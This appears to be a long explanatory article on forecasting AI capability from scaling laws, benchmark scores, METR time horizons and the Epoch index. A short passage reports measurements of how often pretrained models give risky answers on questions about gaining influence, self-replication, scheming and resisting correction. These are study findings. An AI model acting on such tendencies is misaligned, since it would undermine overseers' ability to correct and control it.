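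The extra constants help only if the data reach the break. When every run is far below it, the bracket is close to 1, and c₁, d and f could take almost any values without affecting the fit. Biologists could estimate the bend in the relation between brain and body size because they had data on species from shrews to whales, whereas a developer's runs all lie at the small end of the range of scales the developer cares about.

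*Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Jaini and colleagues, 2026) extends the broken power law to several inputs at once, such as model size, dataset size, training steps and learning rate. Its formula also includes an upper limit on the loss for models that have learned nothing, and terms for cases in which increasing an input makes the model worse. For example, a model can start to get worse on new text if it trains on the same small dataset too many times or if its learning rate is too high. Hoffmann's formula can't represent such cases because its predicted loss always falls as N or D rises.

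Caballero and colleagues compared formulas by fitting each to some of the measurements and testing it on held-out ones. Their formula extrapolated considerably better than Hoffmann's formula and several simplified versions of their own. This is good evidence that its flexibility is useful across varied settings. It is weaker evidence about very long extrapolations, because the example they highlight goes one order of magnitude beyond the data, in several inputs at once. They also chose the test settings themselves, which could have favored their formula.

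One of the rival formulas in that comparison deals with a change that developers can see coming. Muennighoff and colleagues proposed it in 2023 for models that read the same text more than once. It replaces the number of training tokens with an effective number,

U + U·d·(1 − e^(−R/d))

where U is the amount of distinct text, R is the number of times the model repeats it after the first reading, and d is a constant that researchers estimate. The first repeats count almost as much as new text, but the effective number can never exceed U(1 + d). Without repetition, the formula is the same as Hoffmann's. A curve fitted to runs on fresh text can therefore be perfectly accurate and still be too optimistic about a run that has to reuse its data.

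Some researchers forecast with a trained neural network instead of a fixed formula. Hu, Pan and colleagues did this for benchmark accuracy, not loss, in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026). They trained a small network on 144 training runs, covering six model sizes and 24 datasets, with results on 66 benchmarks at many points in each run. The network predicts the rest of a new run from the first 20%. Its average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for an S-shaped curve that converts loss into accuracy, even though the curve used the true future loss.

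The harder tests used models unlike those in the training data. The network had learned from models of 90 million to 1 billion parameters, but it was still more accurate than the fixed formulas on Pythia models of up to 12 billion parameters and on a 7-billion-parameter model with a different architecture. On these models, the errors of the S-shaped curve and a broken power law were about four times as large as on new seeds of models in the training data. The network's 80% prediction intervals contained 77.6% of the actual results. Because its forecasts require data from the first fifth of a run, the network can help a developer decide whether to continue a large run but not whether to start one.

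A learned predictor can also inherit errors from a formula it builds on. The predictor in *Configuration-to-Performance Scaling Law with Neural Ansatz* (2026) predicts a correction to Hoffmann's formula instead of predicting the loss directly. At about 1.07 billion parameters, the largest size in its extrapolation test, its forecasts tended to be too high, partly because Hoffmann's formula already overestimated the loss.

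### Forecasts made before the run

The best argument for simple formulas is their record of predicting results before training. A developer who publishes a forecast in advance can't adjust the curve afterwards to suit the result. Simple formulas also have few constants, so they can't easily fit the noise in small runs.

Marin, a team that builds open language models, ran such a test with Delphi, one of the four datasets that Mlodozeniec and Frei examined. According to *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, Marin's documentation for one of the Delphi models, the team registered a forecast of the loss for its largest run before starting that run. The run trained a model with 25 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens, with a budget of 10^23 operations, 300 times the compute used for the forecast. The forecast was within 0.2% of the actual loss.

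A small error in loss can correspond to a much larger error in compute. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) shows that when a developer always chooses the best balance of parameters and text, the excess loss in Hoffmann's formula falls as a power of compute with exponent αβ/(α + β). With the revised Chinchilla constants, this exponent is 0.178, and the slope of the total loss at Chinchilla's size is about −0.014, compared with Kaplan's −0.05. If Delphi's slope lies between the two, an error of 0.2% in loss corresponds to an error of 4% to 15% in compute. Over a 300-fold increase in compute, the loss itself would fall by 8% to 25%, so the forecast got nearly all of the improvement right.

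Particle physicists have had similar success with a model trained on collision data instead of text. *Predict before you train* (2026) fitted a curve to 136 combinations of compute budget and model size, using the best of several runs for each, and then tested it on five more models trained with up to 113 times the largest budget in the fit. The curve's predictions were off by 0.26% on average and 0.66% at most. OpenAI also reported in 2023 that it had forecast GPT-4's performance from runs that used no more than a thousandth of its compute.

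Marin's forecast was very accurate, even though equally good fits to its smaller runs differ at least 14-fold in compute at almost the same distance. Mlodozeniec and Frei deliberately searched for the most extreme curves, however, and a well-optimised fit will usually lie somewhere between them. Marin also used a fixed rule to adjust the learning rate as runs grew longer, which reduces the risk that poorly chosen settings bend the curve. The forecast shows that this combination of method and data worked once at this distance, but not that 81 small runs were enough to rule out the other curves.

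Forecasts have been less accurate in less controlled tests. When Choshen and colleagues predicted results for the largest models of families that other developers had trained, the typical error was about 4%. *Small-Scale Experiments* cites a survey that found estimates from small models unreliable. Failed forecasts are also less likely to be published, unless the developer registered them in advance, as Marin did.

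A developer can reduce the risk by testing the curve at intermediate scales before the largest run. Marin held out runs at about 3, 27 and 275 times the largest compute budget in the fit, and trained models with several random seeds at those sizes. If the loss is above the curve at 3 times that budget and further above it at 27 times, the fitted slope or floor is probably wrong, and the developer learns this after using about a tenth of the compute that the largest run would need.

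## Why a smooth loss curve does not fix benchmark performance

A developer can't use a loss forecast alone, even one as accurate as Marin's, to predict how many mathematics problems a new model will solve. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) describes the usual two-step method, which is to fit one curve relating loss to training compute and another relating benchmark score to loss. The fitted constants hold only for the benchmark and the kind of model used in the fit.

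Predicting a benchmark score from compute takes several steps, and each adds its own error. Extrapolating from compute to loss has the problems described in the last section. The loss is an average over a lot of text, most of it unrelated to the benchmark, so two models with the same loss can assign quite different probabilities to the right answers. A scoring rule then turns those probabilities into a score, often magnifying small differences.

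### Ten steps in a row

Suppose a task needs ten correct steps, and an error at one step doesn't affect the others. If the model gets each step right with probability p, it completes the task with probability p^10. Raising p from 0.80 to 0.95 therefore raises the success rate from about 11% to 60%. Small forecasting errors also grow: if a developer forecasts a p of 0.95 and the true figure is 0.94, the success rate is about 54% instead of 60%.

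The table assumes a perfectly regular power law, in which the loss per step (−ln p) halves with every tenfold increase in compute.

| Compute | Loss per step | Accuracy per step | Wrong steps out of ten | Whole task correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 20% | 8.0 | 0.00001% |
| 10 | 0.8 | 45% | 5.5 | 0.03% |
| 100 | 0.4 | 67% | 3.3 | 2% |
| 1,000 | 0.2 | 82% | 1.8 | 14% |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 90% | 1.0 | 37% |
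| 100,000 | 0.05 | 95% | 0.5 | 61% |

On a test with 500 such tasks, the first two models would probably both score zero. A researcher with only those scores would see no progress, even though the loss had halved.

Real steps are rarely independent. Suppose each problem takes ten steps, and the model gets 95% of steps right on half of the problems and 65% on the other half. Its average accuracy per step is 80%, but it solves 31% of the problems, not the 11% it would solve if its accuracy were 80% on every problem. So the average accuracy per step doesn't determine the benchmark score, which also depends on how the errors are spread over the problems.

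### Why the wrong options matter

Multiple-choice questions need only one step, but their scores have a different weakness. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) used five model families to follow individual questions from twelve benchmarks through each stage of scoring. For every question, they calculated how closely the score tracked training compute within each family.

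ARC Challenge is a set of school science questions. For about 90% of them, the log-probability that a model assigns to the text of the right answer had a correlation with compute above 0.75. Dividing the probability of the right answer by the total probability of all the options offered cut that share to about 40%. Converting the result to right or wrong lowered the correlations again.

The middle stage makes performance much harder to predict because it brings in the probabilities of the wrong options. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.4 on a question with four options. It answers correctly if it spreads the other 0.6 evenly, giving each wrong option 0.2, but incorrectly if it puts all 0.6 on one wrong option. Larger models typically give more probability to both the right answer and the wrong ones, perhaps because they have learned what a plausible answer looks like.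 But for any given probability of the right answer, the probability on the wrong ones can vary by several orders of magnitude.

The last drop, from probabilities to right or wrong, is less worrying than it looks, because a score with only two values can't closely follow a continuous measure. If the largest tenth of models answered a question correctly and all the others missed it, the pattern would be perfectly regular, but its rank correlation with compute would be only 0.52. This limitation doesn't explain the fall from 90% to 40%, which occurs between two continuous measures.

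### The dispute over sudden gains

In 2022 many researchers thought that models gained abilities without warning as they were scaled up. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, and collected dozens of examples. GPT-3 models scored close to zero on short arithmetic problems until they reached 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA models did so until they reached 68 billion. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, models trained with up to about 10^22 operations did no better than guessing, while those trained with 30 to 50 times as much compute did much better.

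Wei and colleagues' most striking case was Word in Context, which tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model failed it, and its developers suggested that the architecture might be the reason. Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, later beat chance without a major change of architecture. Wei and colleagues cautioned that the model size at which an ability appears isn't fixed, since better training data can lower it.

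The last column of the table above has the same pattern, although the loss does not change suddenly. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, proposed this explanation for the published jumps. They gave GPT-3 models multiplication and addition problems and scored the same answers in two ways. Accuracy on the longer answers jumped when every digit had to be right, but performance improved steadily when they counted the wrong digits instead, as in the table's fourth column. They also used much larger test sets, on which even the smallest models scored above chance.

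They also found that two all-or-nothing scoring rules accounted for over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. This is weaker evidence than rescoring identical answers, because both rules are very common and would account for many results of any kind. Widely spaced model sizes can also make a gradual gain look like a jump. PaLM's gain on Word in Context came between 62 billion and 540 billion parameters, with no model in between to show whether the rise was gradual.

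The jump still matters to users, since a sum with one wrong digit is still wrong. The 2023 reply mainly undermines the claim that such jumps can't be predicted. A researcher who knew the loss per step and the number of steps could have calculated the last column of the table in advance. But a smooth score isn't necessarily predictable. The reply made LaMDA's jumps disappear by using the Brier score, a continuous measure based on squared errors in probabilities. A year later, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues found that the Brier score doesn't restore the lost connection with compute, because it too depends on the probabilities given to the wrong options.

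Later work has found jumps that remain when the scoring rule changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) plotted scores on MMLU and a similar Chinese test against training loss. Performance started to rise only when the loss fell below a certain level, whether the measure was accuracy, the Brier score or the probability of the correct answer. But the models may have been learning to answer with a letter rather than suddenly acquiring knowledge. Distinguishing between these explanations would require asking the same questions in another format.

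Abrupt changes within a single training run are better established. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a study of 34 transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. Every model with more than one layer abruptly became better at using earlier text to predict later text, after training on roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. The change coincided with the formation of circuits called induction heads. It was visible in the loss, so an all-or-nothing scoring rule could not have produced it. But this jump occurred over training time, at a similar point in models of different sizes.

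Random seeds may connect the two kinds of jump. According to the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), repeated runs can split into two groups, one that learns an ability and one that doesn't. If the share of successful runs grows gradually with model size, the average score rises smoothly even though each run either succeeds or fails. A team that trains one model per size would then see a sudden gain at a size that depends partly on luck.

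Researchers still disagree about emergence, partly because they use the word for different things. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) notes that some call any ability "emergent" if nobody explicitly trained the model for it, whether or not it appeared suddenly. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness as contested. Scoring rules and testing few model sizes probably explain many of the 2022 examples, but some abrupt learning is real, and a smooth loss curve doesn't show which tasks it will affect.

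### How many tasks scale predictably

Forecasts of benchmark performance can fail for reasons other than sudden gains. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks on which Gadre and colleagues had tested their models in 2024. They classified 18 (39%) as predictable. As the loss fell, performance on the other 28 either got worse, changed direction, showed no trend, was too noisy to use, or rose in an S-shaped "breakthrough".

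"Predictable" meant that the points lay close to a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss, such as

y = a·e^(cx) + b

where y is the task score, x is the loss, and a, b and c are constants. The paper gives no numerical cut-off for "close", so another team might sort the borderline tasks differently.

The criterion is too strict because it counts every S-shaped curve as a failure, even though researchers have used S-curve formulas to forecast scores. Lourie and colleagues reasonably object that such a curve is hard to extrapolate from its flat lower end. The criterion is lenient in another way, since a curve that fits all the points may still give a poor forecast for a larger model. The tasks that worsened or had no trend would fail under any sensible criterion. But 39% isn't an estimate for benchmarks in general, because the tasks weren't a random sample and the same models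 produced every result. Gadre and colleagues had also found clearer trends when they averaged over many tasks.

The choice of text for measuring loss can also change the conclusion. Gadre's team trained some models on C4, a collection of web pages, and others on RedPajama, a broader mixture. On CoQA, which tests answers to questions in a conversation, the RedPajama models scored better than C4 models with the same loss on C4 text, but worse than C4 models with the same loss on computer code. Each model's CoQA score was the same in both comparisons, and only the text used to measure its loss changed. This is probably because RedPajama contains much more code, so models trained on it can reach a low loss on code without being especially good at conversation.

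Lourie and colleagues also compared Gadre's results with those of Magnusson and colleagues on ten tasks both teams used. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, performance went up and down as loss improved in Gadre's data, where questions had fewer answer options, but followed a clean curve in Magnusson's. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, Gadre's results showed a trend but Magnusson's did not, because Magnusson's models covered too narrow a range of losses. Lourie and colleagues set aside one of the ten tasks because the software used for at least some of Gadre's tests had wrong answers for it. Some apparent failures of scaling therefore come from the test or the range of models, and can be fixed.

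### When forecasts of benchmark scores succeed

In *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, Held, Hall and colleagues (2025) attribute most of the irregularity to such evaluation choices. They tested three ways of asking MMLU questions and measured how much of the variation in the models' loss on the answers could be explained by scale.

| Format | Variation explained by scale | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
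| Model sees lettered options; loss on the letter | 28% | 82.0% |
| Model doesn't see the options; loss on the answer's text | 68% | 57.7% |
| Model sees lettered options; loss on letter and text | 61% | 81.3% |

The third format keeps nearly all of the accuracy and most of the predictability. Held and colleagues used it to fit an S-curve from loss to accuracy that also worked for OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models left out of the fit. This is good evidence for the link between loss and MMLU score. It doesn't test whether compute predicts accuracy for those models, because the link from compute to loss came only from the team's own training sweep.

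Others skip the loss altogether. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, ran 130 experiments at Apple with models of up to 17 billion parameters and predicted accuracy directly from compute:

−log Q = A/C^α

Here Q is the accuracy, C is the training compute, and A and α are constants for each benchmark. On multiple-choice tests, Krajewski and colleagues first rescale Q so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect result scores 1. The ten-step example leads to the same formula, because −ln(p^10) is ten times the loss per step. If that loss is a power law in compute, so is −log Q. The match may be partly a coincidence, because the formula also works on questions with no separate steps, and Krajewski and colleagues do not explain why it holds.

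The researchers fitted the direct formula to smaller runs and predicted the accuracy of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The average error over twelve benchmarks was 2.0 percentage points, ranging from 0.5 on SciQ, a set of science questions, to 5.6 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. In a separate comparison, the direct formula's average error was 1.5 points, compared with 4.4 and 4.7 for two versions of the two-step method. The researchers attribute the difference to errors in the first step that the second step amplifies.

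These forecasts depended on favourable conditions. The team trained every model in the main test on 20 tokens per parameter from the same mixture of text. They excluded runs that scored less than 5 points above chance from the fits, because small models' scores were too noisy. Models trained only on C4 stayed at chance in mathematics and programming, although the formula still fitted eight other benchmarks well. A version that allowed the ratio of tokens to parameters to vary had an average error of 1.8 points on its own held-out runs.

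The results from Apple and from Lourie and colleagues are less contradictory than they seem. Apple's formula can follow an S-curve, but Apple fits it only to results from after a benchmark has begun to respond to scale, so a developer whose small models all score at chance can't use it.

Longer forecasts are possible on some tests. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) predicted how often models would solve problems by writing out an answer. Its forecasts were useful when the largest model in the fit had at least about a hundredth of the target's compute. The error in −log of the success rate then settled at about 10%, which means a forecast between about 47% and 54% for a true success rate of 50%, and between about 0.6% and 1.6% for a true rate of 1%. OpenAI's thousandfold extrapolation to GPT-4 predicted the average log success rate on programming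 problems, but Krajewski and colleagues note that performance on individual problems sometimes got worse with scale while the average improved smoothly.

All these forecasts are for models fresh from pretraining, but the public mostly uses models that developers have trained further to follow instructions. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) points out that this extra training can change a benchmark score substantially without changing pretraining compute. The paper therefore estimates the best score attainable with a given amount of pretraining compute instead of the average.

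### Different curves beneath one average

An accurate forecast of an average can still mislead, because the parts of the average may improve at different rates. Held and colleagues measured this with 255 models, 85 on each of three text collections, using between 10^18 and 10^20 operations per model. They compared the errors on two kinds of test material by dividing one by the other. If each error is a power law in compute F, so is their ratio:

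G = γ·F^Δβ

The constant γ sets the initial gap, and Δβ is the difference between the two rates of improvement. If the material of interest starts with the higher error, the gap closes when Δβ is negative and widens when it is positive.

The gaps mostly closed for the subjects in MMLU. The table shows the excess loss relative to science and mathematics at the smallest and largest compute budgets.

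| Training text | Humanities | Social sciences | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Pile (openly licensed text) | 29% → under 5% | 16% → under 5% | 19% → under 5% |
| DCLM (filtered web pages) | 21% → 12% | 8% → 2% | 4% → 0% |
| Nemotron-CC (web pages and synthetic text) | 21% → 4% | 9% → 0% | 8% → 0% |

Extrapolating this trend would be risky. If the humanities gap on the Common Pile fell from 29% to 5% over a hundredfold increase in compute, Δβ is about −0.045. At that rate, another hundredfold increase would put humanities loss about 15% below science loss. The formula implies this reversal because it has no term for irreducible loss. If each subject's loss has its own floor, the ratio of the two losses will level off instead.

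Loss fell for every variety of English, but not at the same rate. With each tenfold increase in compute, the gap between Canadian and American English narrowed by 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points, while the gap between Nigerian and American English widened by 0.3 to 0.8 points. In models trained on the Common Pile, Nigerian and Singaporean English started within a point of each other, but at the largest budget Singaporean English was about 2% behind American English and Nigerian English about 5%. Across ten varieties, those with more English speakers online improved faster (correlation 0.82 to 0.84). That fits the idea that more training text in a variety speeds up improvement, although the ten countries also differ in many other ways.

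The gaps also depended on how the compute was used. Enlarging the model changed them, but training a model of fixed size on more text barely did. Two developers who increase compute by the same factor could therefore get different gaps.

Held and colleagues measured risk-related behaviour with 154 sets of questions from Anthropic, using the average probability that a model gives to the risky answer. That probability rose with compute for questions about self-improvement, gaining influence and self-replication. It hardly changed for scheming, and for resisting correction it was flat or fell by at most 0.39 percentage points per tenfold increase in compute. An average over all five groups would have hidden these differences. However, the models were small and had only been pretrained, and the largest used about 1/3,000 of GPT-3's compute. Giving a risky answer to a written question is also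 very different from acting on it.

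## Trends over time and the forecasts built on them

Many forecasts of AI progress plot the performance of the best model available at each date, without using compute or loss. The best-known plot of this kind comes from METR, a research non-profit that tests what AI systems can do. Its vertical axis is the 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do the software tasks that a model completes half of the time. The horizon has grown roughly exponentially since 2019, and newspapers have compared the plot to Moore's law.

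In January 2026 METR (2026) released a revised version, Time Horizon 1.1, with 228 tasks. The shortest take a person about a second and none takes more than 30 hours. METR pays professionals to attempt the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For 29% of the tasks it had no usable times and relied on an expert's figure, according to Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. Each AI model then attempts every task several times, and METR fits a curve to its results:

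p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human, and h and β are constants that METR estimates separately for each model. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. β sets how fast the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, METR's figures imply a β of about 0.6, which makes the 80% horizon about a tenth of the 50% horizon.

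A model with a two-hour horizon doesn't necessarily work for two hours, and its chance of success can vary between tasks of that length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was then about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

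### What the intervals cover

METR calculates its confidence intervals by resampling. According to its March 2026 note, *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, it draws families of similar tasks at random, then tasks within each family, then attempts at each task, and refits the curve every time. Drawing whole families first sensibly guards against pseudoreplication. Repeated attempts need the same caution. Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of the sets of attempts by one model at one task either all succeeded or all failed, compared with the roughly 60% expected if the attempts were independent.

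All of this resampling is over tasks, not models. Claude Opus 4.5 has an estimated horizon of 320 minutes, and its interval of 170 to 729 minutes describes how much the estimate could change with other tasks of the same kind. METR's interval for the doubling time means the same thing. Neither interval describes how much the estimates could change if developers had built a different series of models.

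The intervals can also make two models look harder to distinguish than they are. GPT-5's interval, 117 to 480 minutes, overlaps heavily with Opus 4.5's. But both models attempted the same tasks, so an unlucky choice of tasks would tend to move both horizons in the same direction. As with closely related species, the shared error partly cancels when we compare them. METR resamples the tasks separately for each model, so its published intervals don't reflect this cancellation.

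### Eleven records and few developers

METR re-tested 14 models for Time Horizon 1.1, and 11 of them were the best available when they came out. The announcement lists both old and new time horizons for seven models, all from OpenAI or Anthropic. Each company builds on its own earlier work and follows the other's, so the effective sample size is smaller than 11, though nobody has calculated it.

One way to account for the dependence between successive models is to treat progress as a random walk with an upward drift, in which each new model starts from its predecessor's level and adds a step of uncertain size. The steps are then the independent observations. When a researcher adds them up to estimate the average rate of progress, the levels of the intermediate models cancel out, so the estimate depends only on the first and last models.

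In METR's data, the estimated doubling time depends heavily on which model the trend starts from. The first GPT-4, from March 2023, has a time horizon of 3.5 minutes, and Opus 4.5, from November 2025, has one of 320 minutes. That is 6.5 doublings, or one every 151 days. Starting instead from the November 2023 version of GPT-4, which had still reached only 3.6 minutes, gives a doubling every 116 days, because it leaves out eight months of almost no progress.

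Fitting a trend to models that come from few developers, descend from one another and are tested on a single set of tasks mainly makes the interval around the trend too narrow. More data of the same kind would not help much. These problems don't bias the slope in a known direction. Plotting only record-setting models can, because a record is partly due to luck, and the effect of luck grows with the number of models that could have set the record.

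Suppose that developers release two equally capable models in one year and ten equally capable models two years later, and that 95% of measured horizons fall within a factor of two of the true value, with independent errors. The highest measurement will be about 22% too high on average in the first year and about 72% too high in the second. A trend drawn between these two measurements would show a doubling time of about 120 days when the true one is 131. The bias in METR's series is probably smaller, because models tested on the same tasks share much of their error.

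METR's choice of models adds another kind of selection. METR has limited staff, gives priority to models whose autonomy might be dangerous, and warns readers not to treat its chart as a complete record. Its list of recent models without a measured horizon has included Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5.

Compute, data and training methods also improved together over these years, so any attempt to credit the trend to just one of them would be badly biased. Their joint improvement doesn't bias a description of the trend itself.

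### A doubling every 196, 131 or 89 days

The estimated growth rate depends heavily on where the series starts. The table gives METR's doubling times for its old and new sets of tasks. The last column projects Opus 4.5's time horizon of 320 minutes one year ahead, using the rates from the new set.

| Models released | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Horizon a year after 320 minutes |
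|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 19 hours |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 37 hours |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 93 hours |

After one year, the longest forecast is almost five times the shortest. The interval for Opus 4.5, the forecasts' starting point, spans a factor of 4.3, so the choice of starting date by then matters about as much as the uncertainty in the Opus 4.5 estimate. After two years, the longest forecast is 23 times the shortest.

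Fitting the trend to a shorter, more recent period is appealing if progress sped up, because the earlier data then reflect a trend that has ended. But it leaves fewer models, and a forecaster who chooses the period after seeing the data can easily mistake a chance run of strong results for a new trend. METR gives an interval of 107 to 161 days for the doubling time since 2023 but no interval for the doubling time since 2024.

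The measured trend also depends on the tasks. When METR changed them, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell by a fifth. The measured horizons of GPT-4's two versions fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. The estimated doubling time since 2019 stayed the same, partly because METR kept its old values for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 instead of re-testing them.

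### The March correction and the edge of the tasks

In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its fitting program, which had included a penalty on large values of β. The penalty made every curve too shallow, which lowered the 50% horizons of weak models and raised those of strong ones, so the trend looked too steep. Removing the penalty cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

The correction affects the level of the forecasts more than the growth rate. Cutting 320 minutes by the full 20% would lower every forecast in the table by 20%. But that is only about a third of one doubling, and at 89 days per doubling there are more than eight doublings between the start of 2024 and the end of 2025. If only the last point moved, the doubling time would rise to about 92 days. *Dror Poleg's Data Dashboard*, which uses a later METR results file running to April 2026, gives doubling times of about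 188 days overall and 129 days since 2023, so the recent trend is still faster than the overall one.

Other reasonable choices also affect the newest models most. For example, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 when METR changed the data so that the model succeeded on every task under 15 minutes. Improving the record lowered the horizon because the original curve had to be shallow to allow for a few failures on very easy tasks, and a shallow curve crosses 50% at a longer task length. Removing the publicly available tasks lowered the horizon to about 7 hours, mostly because of a handful of machine-learning problems.

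The human completion times may be the largest weakness in METR's time horizons. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length. Only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more have measured human times. The longest times in a noisy list are usually overestimates, which inflates the horizons of models that solve those tasks. METR's rough correction lowers the leading models' horizons by about 30%, but it could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

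These errors would change the doubling time only if they grew with task length. If every human time were twice too long, every horizon would double and the slope would stay the same. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that METR's human testers were a small and biased sample. On this reasoning, that could affect the level of the horizons more than their growth rate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis by the pseudonymous writer ErnestScribbler (2026), reached a similar result by carrying the uncertainty in human times through to the trend. A systematic error as large as the spread between people moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but no variation changed the doubling time by as much as 10%. The analysis could not test whether METR gave harder tasks to stronger people, which would make the error vary with task length and so change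 the slope.

New models haven't settled which rate is right. Opus 4.6 came out about ten weeks after Opus 4.5. For that date, the slowest line in the table predicts about 7 hours and the fastest about 9.4. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. That range includes both predictions. Lee concludes that the apparent acceleration could be real or a statistical artefact.

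When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it also posted a notice that its tasks don't give reliable measurements above 16 hours. The year-ahead forecasts of 19 and 93 hours are both above that limit, so METR can't use these tasks to tell them apart. The two trend lines also separate too slowly to be distinguished below the limit. When the faster one reaches 16 hours, after about 140 days, the slower one is at nearly 9 hours. That gap is less than a factor of two, and METR says the choice of tasks alone often leaves an uncertainty of a factor of two in both directions.

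*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's time horizon measurements in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and some capabilities continued to grow exponentially. Models did worse on work that required judgement. For example, when METR asked them to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful.

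Adding tasks also changes what the axis measures. Nguyen and Fithian replaced METR's straight-line link between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve. They found that, for AI models, tasks that take a person 30 minutes are almost as easy as tasks that take 2 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one therefore requires a much smaller gain in ability than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The curve is close to straight outside that range, but nobody knows whether it stays straight beyond 30 hours. If it flattens there, a small gain in ability would raise the horizon a lot, and if it steepens, the horizon would barely rise even as ability steadily improved.

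### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research group Epoch AI avoids the problem of running out of hard tasks by combining many benchmarks into one scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) set out the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Each model has a capability C, each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope a, and the expected score is

score = 1/(1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

An example with every slope set to 1 shows how the index compares models that were never tested on the same benchmark. An old model scores 50% on an easy benchmark, so its capability equals that benchmark's difficulty. A middle model scores 88% on the easy benchmark and 12% on a hard one, so its capability is 2 units above the easy benchmark's difficulty and 2 units below the hard one's. The hard benchmark is therefore 4 units harder than the easy one, and a new model that scores 50% on it is 4 units ahead of the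 old model.

The comparison between the old and new models depends on the middle model, the one tested on both benchmarks. If its developer tuned it for the easy benchmark, the estimated gap between old and new will be wrong, and the error will carry over to every later model linked through it. Real data have many such links, which reduces the effect of an error in any one of them, but the linking models are often related and may share the same error.

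Nguyen and Fithian note that Epoch's index can use many more tests than METR's measure, but its units have no everyday meaning, unlike METR's minutes of human work. This difference is smaller than it seems, because the abilities they estimated from METR's data without converting to task lengths matched METR's published horizons almost exactly after rescaling (R² = 0.996). METR's plot may therefore track something closer to general ability on its tasks than to task length itself.

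Epoch reported in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* that the best score on its scale rose about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before. This agrees with METR's shorter doubling time since 2024, but the support is only partly independent because the leading models in both series are largely the same. Comparing the two rates also requires a point to mean the same amount of progress at every level, which the scoring formula assumes through its S-shaped curve. A break found by looking at the data needs a stricter test than one predicted beforehand, because a break could have appeared by chance at many dates.

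The most recent evidence of acceleration concerns one developer. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR researchers spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic and found that its models' scores on Anthropic's version of the index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR's overall estimate was roughly a doubling (range 1.3 to 3), according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR cautioned that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make recent growth look fast by comparison.

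Whether a series shows sustained acceleration can depend on which models it includes. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, which finds the report convincing and alarming, acknowledges that the public models alone could also fit a single jump at Mythos with no change in the underlying rate. The case for sustained acceleration comes from Anthropic's unreleased models, and outsiders can't check it because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence as commercially sensitive (Mother Jones, *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?*, 2026).

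### Better methods or more compute

Neither index shows how much of the progress came from using more compute and how much from using it better. Researchers call the second part algorithmic progress and measure it by how much less compute a new method needs to match an old one. The simplest way to separate the two is a regression:

score = constant + b·log₁₀ C + g·year

Here C is the training compute, b is the gain from ten times the compute, and g is the yearly gain at constant compute. The yearly gain equals the gain from g/b tenfold increases in compute, so methods improve compute efficiency by a factor of 10^(g/b) a year.

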